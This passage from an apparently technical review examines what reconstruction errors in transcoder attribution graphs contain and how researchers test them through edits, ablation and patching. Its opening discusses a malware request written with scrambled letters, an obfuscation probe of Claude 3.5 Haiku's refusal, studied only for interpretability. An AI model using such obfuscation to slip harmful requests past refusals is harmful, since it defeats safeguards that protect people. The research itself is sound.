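When Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a malware request with scrambled letters, error nodes at the scrambled words kept them from tracing the model's refusal back to the request.

The refusal suggests that Haiku detected at least something about the request. If so, the original MLPs computed something useful from the scrambled words that the transcoder's features failed to reproduce. The scrambled words probably break into unusual token sequences, for which the transcoder had few training examples. Most of what the MLPs computed from those sequences would then have ended up in the reconstruction errors. Attention would have carried it forward to the start of the reply, where it helped activate the refusal features.

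Ameisen and colleagues offer the same general explanation. They would expect a transcoder to predict the model's activity poorly on this prompt because it is far from typical text. They add that even a transcoder with no error on its training text might have learned a different function from the model's, and so have large errors on other kinds of input. Low error on ordinary text is therefore weak evidence that error will be low on scrambled text.

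The example is a single prompt, though, with no matched control, such as the same request in normal spelling. Lindsey and colleagues come close to supplying one in their study of Haiku. They traced refusals of harmful requests and found features for harmful requests in general, which receive input from features for particular kinds of harm. The method can therefore trace some refusals, but because the requests were different, this doesn't show how much of the error came from the spelling.

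The case also shows why a single error share for the whole graph may not be enough. The features that start a refusal might receive part of their input from the tokens that mark the beginning of the assistant's turn. That part would trace back to the prompt and raise the replacement score without explaining what triggered the refusal. For this prompt, the error share of the refusal features, broken down by position, would be more informative than the graph's replacement score.

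### A changed model: editing one fact

Scrambling a prompt changes its tokens, its meaning and often its length at once. In *Circuit-Diff*, Friedman and Song (2026) kept the prompt the same and edited the model instead. They wanted to find the features that carry a particular fact, so they first had to check whether a transcoder still works on an edited model.

They used Gemma-2-2B with a public CLT of 426,000 features. The edits came from MEMIT, a method that makes small changes to the MLP weights of several layers, here layers 3 to 10, so that the model gives a different answer to one factual question. In their main example, the edited model places the Eiffel Tower in Rome. They ran 20 trials with one edited fact each, and in each trial they built graphs from the original and the edited model with the same, unchanged CLT. There were three kinds of prompt:

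- the prompt that asks for the edited fact
- paraphrases of it
- "neighborhood" prompts, which ask the same question about other subjects that share the original answer, such as other landmarks in Paris

On the edited prompts, the replacement score fell by a median of about 0.3 and completeness by about 0.06. The drop also appeared on the paraphrases, but neither score changed much on the neighborhood prompts.

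This before-and-after comparison isolates a cause much better than comparing two different prompts could, because the wording, length and transcoder stay the same and so can't explain the drop. The neighborhood prompts also rule out general damage. If the edit had disturbed the whole model, or made the CLT worse everywhere, their scores should have fallen too. The remaining explanation is a mismatch between the new computation in the MLPs and a transcoder that learned to imitate the old one.

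The definition of the error shows how the mismatch arises. At the first edited layer, the residual stream is still the same as in the original model, so the CLT produces the same reconstruction $\hat{y}$ as before. If the edit changes the MLP's output from $y$ to $y + \Delta$, the new error is

$$(y + \Delta) - \hat{y} = e + \Delta$$

where $e$ is the old error. Everything that the edit contributes at this layer therefore goes into the error node. In the later edited layers the stream already contains $\Delta$, some features may respond to it, and the division is less clean.

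Recognizable features still appear further on. In the Eiffel Tower example, the top-ranked newly active feature responds to phrases like "in Rome, Italy", and another promotes words related to Italy. The transcoder already had features for Rome, but it could not represent the step that now leads from the Eiffel Tower to Rome. A graph can therefore contain sensible features for the answer even when much of their input comes from errors.

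Friedman and Song take the larger fall in the replacement score as a sign that error nodes absorb what the CLT can no longer represent, but they say they infer this from two aggregate scores. Splitting the added error by layer and position would test their interpretation. If they are right, most of the added error should be at the last token of the subject ("Tower" in the example) in layers 3 to 10, where MEMIT makes its change.

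Each graph traces the answer its model is supposed to give, which is "Paris" before the edit and "Rome" after it, so some of the drop could come from the change of target. The neighborhood prompts don't control for this, because their answers stay the same. A researcher could check by tracing "Rome" in the unedited model on a prompt about a landmark that is in Rome. If that graph scored as well as the one for "Paris", the change of target would be unlikely to explain the drop.

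The size of the remaining error is also less certain than the drop. In a follow-up experiment with larger numbers of edits, the median replacement score on edited prompts was 0.47 after one edit. If the median before the edit was about 0.3 higher, the error share more than doubled, from roughly 0.23 to 0.53. But Friedman and Song describe the Eiffel Tower prompt's score of 0.49 as at the low end of the range after an edit, which is hard to reconcile with a median of 0.47.

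The scores fell only slightly as the number of edited facts in one model rose from ten to a thousand. The median replacement score was 0.36 with ten edits and stayed near 0.35 up to a thousand, while completeness fell from 0.85 to 0.82. The number of active features per token rose almost sevenfold over the same range. Extra active features can raise the scores, but on these prompts they evidently did not make up for the mismatch.

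### Why further training did not help

Friedman and Song also tried to repair the CLT by training it further on the edited model's activations, using general text from Wikipedia, but the scores recovered very little.

Their stopping rule explains most of this result. They checked every 100 steps and stopped training once the edited model, running on the CLT's reconstructions, predicted Wikipedia text as well as the original model had before the edit. In all 20 trials, this happened at the first check, after about 181,000 tokens. Changing a single fact makes almost no difference to performance on general text, so by this measure there was nothing to repair.

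The experiment therefore doesn't rule out that training for longer, or on text about the edited fact, could restore the score. But average quality returned to normal after retraining while the graph for the edited prompt remained poor. This is the clearest example in this literature of how poorly a corpus average can predict the result for a single prompt.

This makes it important to know which version of a model a transcoder was made for. Developers often finetune a model after its first release, and a researcher may be tempted to use the original version's transcoder on the new one. Finetuning usually changes many more weights than one MEMIT edit, and its effects may not be limited to a few prompts. Researchers would need to measure separately how much finetuning raises the error share on typical prompts, and an average over general text would be a poor way to do so.

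### Rare concepts and missing features

Even when the text is ordinary and the model hasn't changed, a transcoder may lack a feature that the prompt requires. Ameisen and colleagues attribute some of their errors to this, since their dictionaries are too small to have a feature for every concept the model might have learned. Average graph scores improve with the number of features, which supports their explanation. The missing concepts are probably mostly rare, because a feature that is seldom active does little to reduce the average error in training.

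A small gap in the dictionary can produce a large error share. If one feature is missing from a chain of similar features, like the Copenhagen chain on the Zagreb prompt, its contribution becomes an error, and the researcher can't trace that path any further back. Ameisen and colleagues call this "chain-breaking" and consider it less of a risk with CLTs than with per-layer transcoders.

The evidence that rare concepts raise the error share is less direct than the evidence for a changed model. Averages improve with dictionary size, but they don't show that the improvement came from prompts about rare concepts. The *Circuit-Diff* experiment helps a little, because the transcoder could not have learned the edited fact, and the error rose only on prompts that needed it. A rare fact that the transcoder failed to learn might have a similar effect. Establishing this would require comparing error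 shares for common and rare facts, using the same sentence pattern and the same model.

A missing feature is also easy to confuse with a missing mechanism. Lindsey and colleagues found that in about half of the rhyming poems they looked at, Haiku activated features for possible rhyme words at the line break, before it wrote the second line. In the other half, either the CLT had no features for the planned words or Haiku did not plan. Error nodes could help decide between the two. If Haiku has a plan that the CLT can't represent, the error nodes at the line break should have considerable influence on the final word. If they have hardly any, it is more likely that Haiku did not plan. But considerable influence wouldn't show that Haiku planned, since the error might contain something other than a plan.

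### Length, language, task and chat format

For other properties of a prompt there are reasons to expect an effect but hardly any measurements.

*Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) has the most relevant data on length. It compares SAEs that describe single tokens with two designs meant to describe whole turns of a conversation, and scores unpruned graphs for 300 conversations, 100 each with two, four and six turns. The three designs rank in the same order at every length, so a comparison between designs on short conversations seems to carry over to somewhat longer ones. The paper suggests, but does not test, that length could affect the scores because longer conversations might spread the computation over more features, or because the input tokens might account for less of the total influence. The paper also studies SAEs rather than transcoders,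 and six turns is still a fairly short conversation. With transcoder graphs, a limit on the number of features can also make the error share on a long prompt look larger than it is.

Language, like scrambled text, could plausibly raise the error share, because a transcoder that saw little French in training should reconstruct French prompts less well. Ameisen and colleagues published graphs that could be used for a first test, covering the prompt about Michael Jordan's sport in both English and French, with a CLT and with per-layer transcoders. Their average scores, however, come from the Pile prompts and are not divided by language. Birardi and Paulo worked only in English and noticed that their rules for grouping features did not transfer well to French, but this is a limitation of the grouping and is not evidence about the size of the errors.

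Evidence on how the error share varies between tasks is also indirect. Birardi and Paulo tried to redirect the model's answer by swapping groups of features, for example to make it name the capital of a different state. The best version of each swap succeeded for 78% of pairs in questions about books and 73% in those about state capitals, but only 42% in those about companies and 19% in those about paintings. They could not tell whether their grouping, the graphs or the CLT caused the failures. A much larger error share on the painting prompts would suggest that the CLT was the cause, while similar error shares would make the other explanations more likely.

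The effect of chat format is hard to separate from the causes already described. A chat prompt contains markers and phrasings that are rare in ordinary text, and the model that answers it has usually been finetuned. If the transcoder was trained on the version before finetuning, using only ordinary text, both the input and the weights differ from those it was trained on. A researcher can separate the effects of format and finetuning by running the same chat prompt through both versions of the model, with the same transcoder and target token. A high error share on both versions would point to the format, while one on only the finetuned version would point to the changed weights.

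## What do the error terms contain, and what happens when they are removed?

With an error share of 0.4, the errors could be noise that has no effect on the answer, or they could contain the fact that decided it, which would be a serious gap. The score is the same in both cases, so a researcher has to find out what the errors do. Research on SAEs gives some idea of what errors contain in general. For a single prompt, the researcher can remove or replace the errors and see how the output changes.

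### Are the errors noise?

The same prompt, model and transcoder always produce the same errors, so the errors aren't random. A per-layer transcoder's error depends only on the MLP's input, while a CLT's also depends on the residual stream at earlier layers. But the dependence could be so complicated that the errors are effectively random.

In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) tested how much of an SAE's error a linear formula could predict. They used SAEs for the residual streams of three open models, Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and collected about 247,000 activations on text from the Pile. They used 150,000 of these to fit the matrix that best predicts the error from the activation, and tested it on the rest. The matrix explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error vector, depending on the SAE. A second linear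 formula predicted the error's squared length and typically explained 70–95% of its variance, though it did worse in the first and last few layers.

Part of this could have a trivial explanation. SAE reconstructions tend to be too short (by about 10% for the SAEs tested on the Gemma models), and a formula could predict that shortfall and nothing else about the error. The predicted error would then point in the same direction as the activation, with a cosine similarity near 1. Engels and colleagues found a similarity of about 0.5, so the formula must predict more than the shortfall.

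They also compared SAEs of different sizes on the same tokens. Larger SAEs had smaller errors, but the tokens they reconstructed worst were mostly the same as for smaller SAEs. If transcoders behave similarly, a researcher could use a small one to find the tokens in a prompt that are hard to reconstruct, but a larger one probably wouldn't make those tokens easy.

### Missing features and other errors

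The linear formula divides the error into two parts. If $B_{\text{err}}$ is the fitted matrix, then

$$x - \text{SAE}(x) = \underbrace{B_{\text{err}}\,x}_{\text{linear error}} + \underbrace{\big(x - \text{SAE}(x) - B_{\text{err}}\,x\big)}_{\text{nonlinear error}}$$

In the middle layers, the nonlinear error stayed about constant as the SAE gained features, provided that the number of active features per token didn't change. The linear error shrank. Engels and colleagues infer that the features a larger SAE gains must have been part of the smaller SAE's linear error, and they call this part absent features. They estimate from the curve of the shrinking error that some linear error would remain even in a very large SAE. The error therefore has three components: absent features, the remaining linear error and the nonlinear error.

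The three-way division relies on extending trends beyond existing SAEs, and in other layers the nonlinear error fell somewhat as the SAEs grew. However, there is some direct evidence that the linear and nonlinear parts differ. Engels and colleagues trained a new SAE on each part of the error from a single layer of Gemma 2 9B. The SAE for the nonlinear part missed 59% of the variance, compared with 54% for the linear part, and its features scored about five percentage points lower on an automated interpretability test. These small differences from one layer fit the idea that the nonlinear part contains fewer undiscovered features, but the linear part was also hard to break down into features.

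Both parts of the error affect the model's predictions, so researchers can't treat the nonlinear part as harmless. When Engels and colleagues put an SAE's reconstruction into the model and added back only one part of the error, the predictions improved roughly in proportion to the size of that part.

A transcoder's errors could have a different makeup from an SAE's, because a transcoder imitates a computation instead of copying an activation. Running the same regression from an MLP's input to its transcoder's error would show how much of the error is linear. Ameisen and colleagues mention transcoders with an added skip connection, a direct linear route from input to output, which could absorb the linear part. This would improve the reconstruction, but the absorbed part would be in a large matrix instead of in features that a person can name.

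### Errors compared with random changes of the same size

Comparing their effects is another way to test whether errors are like noise. Gurnee (2024) found that replacing a model's activations with SAE reconstructions damaged the model's predictions more than moving the activations the same distance in a random direction, and he called the errors pathological.

Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, repeated the test and got the same result, but they argued that the comparison was unfair. A model's activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and a random direction mostly doesn't reflect this. They therefore added random changes that resemble the differences between real activations. These changes generally had effects closer to those of the SAE errors, and at layer 6 of GPT-2 the two effects were nearly the same. Engels and colleagues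 summarize this and a related study as showing that the difference disappears with the better comparison, but Lee and Heimersheim are more cautious because the result varied considerably between layers.

So SAE errors may not be unusually harmful, but they seem to affect the output about as much as real differences between activations do, which is a reason to take them seriously in an attribution graph. An error that lies along the directions the model uses can connect strongly to later features, whereas a random vector would connect only weakly to most of them, because in a high-dimensional space it is almost perpendicular to any given encoder vector.

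Even good reconstructions can make a model perform worse when it runs on them. According to *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), Gao and colleagues found that SAE errors can reduce a model's performance to that of a model trained with only 10% of the computing power. The survey adds that researchers have not adequately measured how the errors change what a model writes. Average loss is not enough to measure these changes because it doesn't show which answers changed.

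### Why backward tracing stops at an error node

Errors have causes like any other part of the computation, even though they appear in the graph as nodes without inputs. Changing an earlier word would usually change the errors after it.

The error share therefore measures only how much of the influence can't be traced back to the prompt, not how much came from somewhere else. In the small graph used earlier to calculate the scores, the error share was 0.344 even though all the influence came from the prompt, a single token.

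Some of the missing connections may be recoverable. Engels and colleagues tried to predict the SAE error at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B from the SAE reconstructions of the components that feed into it. Each component explained only 6–10% of the error. They suggest that even this could help circuit analysis, because a researcher could draw edges into an error node for the part that earlier features predict. Most of the error would still have no incoming edges.

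A researcher can also differentiate $\text{MLP}(x) - \text{TC}(x)$ at the recorded input to calculate how the error responds to small changes in the residual stream. This shows which earlier features the error depends on at that input. But the calculation goes back through the MLP's own neurons, which transcoders were meant to avoid, and the result may not hold for larger changes.

The outgoing edges of an error node are easier to use because the graph already contains them. If the errors at the last position of the acronym prompt had strong positive edges to the features for saying "DAG", the researcher would know that the missing part helped produce the answer, but not which words it came from.

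### Removing the errors on one prompt

The broadest removal test compares the original model with the uncorrected replacement model on the prompt. The researcher runs both and checks whether the most likely next token is the same. The researcher also calculates the KL divergence between the original's distribution $P$ and the replacement's distribution $Q$:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_t P(t)\,\ln\frac{P(t)}{Q(t)}$$

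Both measures, top-token agreement and divergence, are necessary because they can disagree. Suppose the original model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, and the replacement gives them 0.34, 0.36 and 0.30. The top token has changed, but the divergence is only 0.001, so the errors barely matter. If the original instead gives 0.65, 0.20 and 0.15 and the replacement gives 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, the top token is the same, but the divergence is 0.127 because the errors account for much of the model's confidence.

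If the answer stays the same when the error terms are removed, the features can produce it without them on this prompt. The features might produce it differently from the original model, so this makes the graph more credible but doesn't confirm the mechanism. If the answer changes, something in the errors was necessary, but the test doesn't show which errors or why.

The uncorrected replacement model may lose the original answer because it computes its own attention patterns, and a small error in an early layer can make a head attend to the wrong token. The researcher can rerun the test with the patterns fixed at their recorded values. If this restores the answer, the errors mattered mainly because they changed where the heads attended, which the attribution graph doesn't explain anyway.

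Researchers can find out which errors matter by removing them at one layer or token position at a time, starting with the most influential. There are two ways to do this, and each tests something different.

- In the local replacement model, the researcher deletes one error and keeps all the others. This shows whether the graph's own account depends on that error. However, the later errors were recorded with the deleted one in place, so they no longer match the inputs of their layers.
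- In the original model, the researcher replaces one MLP output with its reconstruction and lets every later layer compute normally. This shows whether the original model needs what the transcoder missed there. Later layers may partly make up for the loss.

The second version is usually more informative, because the question is about the original model. Removing errors one at a time can still miss their effect if two errors contain the same information, since deleting either one may change nothing while deleting both changes the answer. Removing all the errors at a position, or over a range of layers, as a group can reveal this. For comparison, removing errors of similar size at a place with little influence shows how much the output changes when the deleted errors are expected to matter little.

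### Replacing errors with averages or with another prompt's errors

Deleting an error removes everything in it, including parts that have nothing to do with the question. Many of a transcoder's errors might share a component across all prompts of a certain kind, and the normal operation of later layers may depend on that component. The researcher can keep it by replacing each error with its average over related prompts. For the acronym prompt, the related prompts could use other invented organizations whose names have the same number of tokens, so that each position plays the same role.

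An exchange is more specific. The researcher takes two prompts that differ in one respect and runs one of them with the errors from the other. Marks and colleagues define the effect of such a swap for any part $\mathbf{a}$ of the model, including an error term, as

$$\text{IE} = m\big(x_{\text{clean}} \mid \text{do}(\mathbf{a} = \mathbf{a}_{\text{patch}})\big) - m(x_{\text{clean}})$$

Here $m$ is a number calculated from the output, $x_{\text{clean}}$ is the prompt under study, and $\mathbf{a}_{\text{patch}}$ is the value of $\mathbf{a}$ on the other prompt. In their example, the prompts are "The teacher" and "The teachers", and $m$ is the log probability of "are" minus that of "is".

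Suppose $m$ is −3 for "The teacher" and +3 for "The teachers". If swapping in all the errors from "The teachers" raises $m$ from −3 to −1.8, the errors account for 1.2 of the 6-point difference, or 20%. The researcher can then swap the features instead and keep the original errors. The two percentages may not add up to 100%, because features and errors can interact.

The prompts need to have matching token positions. Language models of this kind process tokens from left to right, so everything before the first token that differs, including the errors, is identical in both prompts. Only the errors from that token onward need to be exchanged.

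The results of these tests are most useful in combination:

| Errors deleted | Errors averaged | Errors exchanged | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer survives | Answer survives | Little effect | The features are enough to produce this answer |
| Answer changes | Answer survives | Little effect | The errors supply something that all the related prompts need |
| Answer changes | Answer changes | Output moves towards the other prompt's answer | The errors contain information about what distinguishes the two prompts |
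| Answer changes | Answer changes | Little effect | The errors contain something specific to the prompt that the two prompts share |

The result in the third row would most undermine a proposed mechanism. If a graph seems to show how the model determines that the subject is singular, but the errors also contain that information, the graph is missing at least one route to the answer.

### How removal disturbs the rest of the model

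All of these tests can mislead, because they put the model into states it doesn't normally reach. Its later layers learned to work with complete MLP outputs. If the answer changes after a deletion, the error may have contained something necessary, or the later layers may have handled an unusual input poorly. In the uncorrected replacement model, this problem builds up from layer to layer.

Replacing a single activation with its reconstruction seems to disturb the model fairly little. In *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) gradually moved an activation towards various targets and recorded the step at which the model responded most sharply. On average, this was about step 41 for both real activations and SAE reconstructions, and step 52 for random targets. They conclude that reconstructions mostly behave like real activations,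 with a small consistent difference. The experiment doesn't cover replacing every MLP in a model at once, which is a much bigger change.

The sharp response is also a reason to remove errors gradually. A researcher can multiply them by 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0, and check the output at each step. If the probability of the answer falls steadily, each part of the error was probably contributing to it. If the probability hardly changes and then collapses, the collapse may reflect the model's tolerance for unusual inputs more than what the error contained.

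Another check is to substitute errors from an unrelated prompt, which have a realistic size and direction but no relevant content. If this disrupts the answer much less than deleting the errors does, the model may only need some error of the usual kind to be present. If swapping errors between the two matched prompts moves the output towards the other answer, and substituting errors from unrelated prompts doesn't, a general disturbance is unlikely to explain the effect. Swapping errors therefore gives better evidence of what they contain than deleting them does, even though it also creates a combination of features and errors that never occurs naturally.

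### What removal did to SAE circuits

Marks and colleagues tested removal on subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M, using SAEs for the residual stream as well as for attention and MLP outputs. The model had to choose the correct verb form after phrases such as "The athlete that the managers like". They measured how well a circuit $C$ accounts for this ability by its faithfulness:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\emptyset)}{m(M) - m(\emptyset)}$$

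where $m(M)$ is the full model's average score, and $m(C)$ is the score when everything outside the circuit is set to its average over the dataset. For $m(\emptyset)$, every part of the model is set to its average. A faithfulness of 1 means that the circuit performs as well as the full model, and 0 means that it does no better than the averages.

Removing the residual-stream errors from the circuits severely disrupted the model and limited how faithful even large circuits could be. Removing the MLP and attention errors did less damage. *RelP* (2025), which presents another method for finding circuits, repeated the test on subject-verb agreement and found the same pattern.

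Because this measure sets the parts outside a circuit to their average values, these results belong with the averaging test. The averages cover sentences with both singular and plural subjects, so they contain no information about whether a given sentence's subject is singular or plural. The severe disruption therefore suggests that the residual-stream errors contained something specific to each sentence, though perhaps not the subject's number.

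The features were necessary too. In this task, Marks and colleagues eliminated the model's ability to produce the right verb form by removing a few features from the circuit, even with every error left in place. The features also did much worse without the residual-stream errors.

The milder result for MLP errors is more relevant to transcoder graphs. The residual stream contains everything that earlier layers have written, so an SAE that reconstructs it badly can lose information from any of them. A transcoder replaces only what one MLP adds and leaves the rest of the stream unchanged. But Pythia-70M is a very small model, and MLP errors might matter more in larger models or for tasks that depend on stored facts.

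*Sparse Feature Circuits* also reports a faithfulness of 0.21 for an 86-node circuit for agreement across a relative clause. That circuit still includes error nodes, so the low score is not the result of removing them. Marks and colleagues set a high threshold for including nodes to keep the circuit small enough to label by hand, and it recovers 21% of the gap between the averages and the full model. This is less than one would expect from their finding that fewer than 100 nodes explain most of the performance, but that finding is an average over four types of sentence, and this type may be one of the harder ones.

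More recent work on feature circuits usually keeps the errors. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) follows Marks and colleagues in treating each error as a node that can join the circuit if its estimated effect is large enough. This can make a circuit look better than it is, because an error node contains a whole vector, whereas a feature contributes only one direction.

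*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) calculates the errors on the original input and holds them fixed, so that inserting the SAEs doesn't change the model's output. If a researcher then replaces the feature values with those from a different input, the errors still contain any information they held about the original. A circuit could appear to preserve the right answer partly because the errors preserved it. Repeating the test with errors from the other input would show how much the original errors contributed.

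### What happens when every error is removed at once

The broadest version of the test removes every error at once and leaves attention free to change. Ameisen and colleagues ran it when they measured how often the uncorrected replacement model agrees with the original. With the largest CLT for the 18-layer model, the two agreed 50% of the time. Agreement rose with the size of the CLT, and CLTs did better than per-layer transcoders. Ameisen and colleagues call this evaluation "hard" because one mistake anywhere in the computation can spoil the output.

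Their choice of prompts also made the test hard. Because they excluded the model's most confident predictions, more of the remaining ones had top tokens with similar probabilities, where a small shift can change which token ranks first. Some of the disagreements could therefore have involved very little change in the distribution, as the example with three nearly equal probabilities shows.

The 50% figure is a useful comparison for someone studying one prompt. Removing all the errors often changes the answer even with a good CLT, so a changed answer is a reason to run the more selective tests, but not enough on its own to discard the graph. If the answer stays the same, the prompt has passed a test that about half of the prompts in that set failed.

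The top token is a strict criterion, and a model can lose some abilities while keeping others. For example, in *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) trained transcoders for FLUX.1[schnell], which turns a text prompt into an image by removing noise in four steps. The model processes text and image in separate streams for its first 19 blocks and together for another 38. They replaced the 32 MLPs in both streams of the first 16 blocks with transcoders and added nothing to correct the errors.

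Mazur and colleagues compared the final outputs of the original and replacement models on 512 prompts, before the outputs were converted into pixels. The average cosine similarity was 0.78, which is hard to interpret without a comparison, such as the similarity between two images that the original model makes from the same prompt with different starting noise. The ten example pictures in the paper are more informative. In these, the replacement model kept the overall composition, object placement, broad shapes and style, and differed mostly in fine details such as textures, small objects and sharp edges.

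Mazur and colleagues conclude that their transcoders are faithful enough for circuit analysis. That seems reasonable for questions about composition, such as why the house is on the left, but less so for questions about the texture of its roof. The test was less demanding than the one on the 18-layer language model, because the last 41 blocks kept their original MLPs and may have repaired some of the damage. Mazur and colleagues judged what survived by looking at a few images, whereas for many of their intervention experiments they used annotators who didn't know which condition they were seeing.

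The errors also mattered more in the image stream than in the text stream. In the pruned graphs for image-stream features, error nodes supplied 30% of the target's input and features supplied 46%. In the graphs for text-stream features, features supplied 84%. The error nodes include paths that the search left unexplored, so not all of the 30% comes from transcoder error. But the transcoders did reconstruct the image stream much less accurately, missing 4–30% of the variance, compared with about 1% or less for the text stream.

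Before removing the error terms, the researcher should decide which part of the model's behavior the replacement has to preserve. If the question is why the model refused a request, the replacement only needs to refuse, in any words. If the question is why the model named a particular city, the researcher should measure the difference in log probability between that city and the most plausible alternative, because the replacement could still answer with a city but not the same one.

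## Can a prompt with a small error share still be explained wrongly?

A researcher can get an error share close to zero and still explain the prompt wrongly, because error nodes contain only the part of the MLP outputs that the transcoder failed to reproduce on that prompt. They do not show why attention heads attended where they did, whether the transcoder reached a correct output in the same way as the MLP, or anything about features that stayed inactive.

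### What attention moved, and why

Ameisen and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku continues the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt". Their graph has edges from features for the word "Sally" directly to features for saying "Sally" and to the "Sally" logit. This explains the prediction by the earlier appearance of "Sally" in the text, which is correct but leaves out the interesting step.

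Induction heads probably perform the missing step. These attention heads find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy whatever came after it. Here the current token is "Aunt", and the earlier "Aunt" was followed by "Sally". Researchers had already worked out this mechanism in small two-layer models with attention but no MLPs, so Ameisen and colleagues knew what their graph was missing. They concede that their method could count as a step backwards on this prompt.

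The error share doesn't reveal the gap, because the path from "Sally" to the output starts at an input token and so counts as fully explained. The small attention-only models are an extreme case because they have no MLPs and therefore no error nodes. Their error share would be zero on every prompt, but the graph would never show why a head attended to one word instead of another.

A prompt with a small error share can still be explained wrongly when several explanations fit the same graph. The model might attend to "Sally" because the word follows "Aunt", or because it is the only name in the text. Either reason would produce the same edges, but the two explanations predict different answers for a text that mentions Aunt Sally and then Uncle Bob.

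The same problem arises with a multiple-choice question, where the mechanism is harder to guess. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku in what year World War II ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865, and traced the "B" in its correct answer. The main path starts at a feature that is active on tokens following "(B)", and another path runs directly from the letter itself. The graph doesn't show how the model determined that 1945 was the right year, and it might have looked much the same if Haiku had guessed.

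After searching further, the researchers found three features that seem to be active on the correct option of multiple-choice questions. Interventions showed that these features were crucial to the answer. The researchers suspect the features help attention find the right option, but stress that much of this is conjecture. The model might instead mark "B" and "1945" as belonging together and attend directly to the letter "B".

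Ameisen and colleagues say they found many prompts on which frozen attention made their graphs "essentially useless", and that they chose case studies in which attention was not central. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) points out that the earlier feature circuits of Marks and colleagues and of Dunefsky and colleagues also treat attention as a constant.

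There is a way to trace attention with features. Before a head turns its scores into a pattern, its score for attending from position $i$ to position $j$ is, up to a constant factor,

$$s_{ij} = x_i^\top M\, x_j$$

where $x_i$ and $x_j$ are the normalized residual stream vectors at the two positions and $M$ is the head's matrix for comparing them. Each vector is a sum of contributions from features, errors and other sources. If $u_a$ are the contributions to $x_i$ and $v_b$ those to $x_j$, then

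$$s_{ij} = \sum_a \sum_b u_a^\top M\, v_b$$

Each term comes from a pair of contributions, one from each position. For "Aunt Sally", we would expect a large term pairing a feature active on "Aunt" at the last position with a feature at "Sally" that represents "the previous word was Aunt". Ameisen and colleagues suggested this approach but saw two difficulties. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of features, and the important behavior may be spread over several heads, so that no single head's pairs explain it.

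*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) turned the idea into a method that explains attention patterns through feature interactions and adds this information to attribution graphs. In principle, such a graph can show why the model attended to "Sally". But most people still build graphs with frozen attention, and the standard scores come from such graphs. Draye and colleagues' 2026 library freezes attention patterns, and they list attention attribution as future work.

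Transcoder errors would also affect an explanation of attention, possibly more than they affect the rest of the graph, because an attention score depends on pairs of components, one from each of two positions, and a pair is interpretable only if both components are. As a rough illustration, if features supply 80% of what matters at each position, pairs of features supply only about 64% of the score.

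### Inactive and mislabeled features

A feature can determine the answer by staying inactive. In a study of hallucinations, Ameisen and colleagues found features in Haiku that promote replies such as "I can't answer that". Features for well-known people and for questions with known answers suppress these "can't answer" features. To explain why the model confidently invents a fact, a researcher must find out what kept the "can't answer" features inactive, but the graph includes only active features.

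Suppose a "can't answer" feature is active only when its total input is above 0. It receives +3 from features that are active on any question and −5 from a feature for a familiar name, so its total input is −2 and its activation is 0. The weight of each outgoing edge is the feature's activation times the connection strength, so these weights are also 0 and the feature drops out of the graph. If the familiar-name feature had contributed −2 instead, the "can't answer" feature would have been active and the model might have declined to answer. The graph has no error node here either, because the transcoder correctly predicted that the feature would be off.

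A researcher who suspects that a particular inactive feature matters can add it to the graph by hand. To find candidates, Ameisen and colleagues paired prompts about a known person (Michael Jordan) with prompts about an unknown one ("Michael Batkin") and focused on features that were active in at least one prompt of each pair. This works if the researcher can think of a suitable second prompt. They also suggest searching for inactive features that would become active if one other feature were removed, which would require less guessing.

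Active features can mislead too if they are mislabeled. The scores depend only on edge weights, so renaming every feature in a graph would leave its error share unchanged. Two-digit addition is one of the few tasks on which researchers can check labels exhaustively, because they can plot a feature's activity over all 10,000 problems. When Ameisen and colleagues did this, they found that they had misread some features by relying on text examples alone. They had taken one feature to mean "the sum ends in 5", but it was active for problems like 36 + 59, where one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and not for 37 + 58, which also ends in 5.

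Labels outside arithmetic are probably less reliable. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them, although a true "say 'during'" feature should be. A supernode with that label may describe one prompt well and still suggest a more general mechanism than the model has.

### The right output by different steps

Training rewards a transcoder for matching the MLPs' outputs with few active features, but doesn't require it to compute those outputs the way the MLPs do. A cross-layer transcoder is especially free to compute them differently, because an early feature can write directly to the outputs of later MLPs.

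The "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:" prompt may be an example. In the per-layer graph, Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and then Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforce each other from layer to layer. In the CLT graph, layer 1 features contribute directly to the later layers, and this mutual reinforcement disappears. Ameisen and colleagues say that the CLT is unfaithful to the original model if that model also has this reinforcement. They say "if" because the per-layer transcoders are an approximation too.

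If the exchange is real, suppressing the Denmark features halfway through the model should weaken the later Copenhagen features, which the CLT graph gives no reason to expect. Even then, the CLT tends to have a smaller error share because its paths are shorter.

A small invented example shows why training can favor such shortcuts. The inputs $a$, $b$ and $c$ are each 0 or 1, and all three are in the residual stream from the start. Two successive MLPs compute

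$$u = \text{ReLU}(a + b - 1), \qquad v = \text{ReLU}(u + c - 1)$$

so $u$ is 1 when $a$ and $b$ are both 1, and $v$ is 1 when $u$ and $c$ are both 1. A faithful transcoder has one feature for each step, and both are active when all three inputs are 1. A CLT can instead use two features at the first layer:

$$F = \text{ReLU}(a + b + c - 2), \qquad G = \text{ReLU}(a + b - c - 1)$$

$F$ is active only when all three inputs are 1, and it writes 1 to both $u$ and $v$. $G$ is active only when $a$ and $b$ are 1 and $c$ is 0, and it writes 1 to $u$. These two features give the correct outputs for all eight input combinations, and at most one of them is active at a time. A penalty on active features therefore favors this version over the faithful one.

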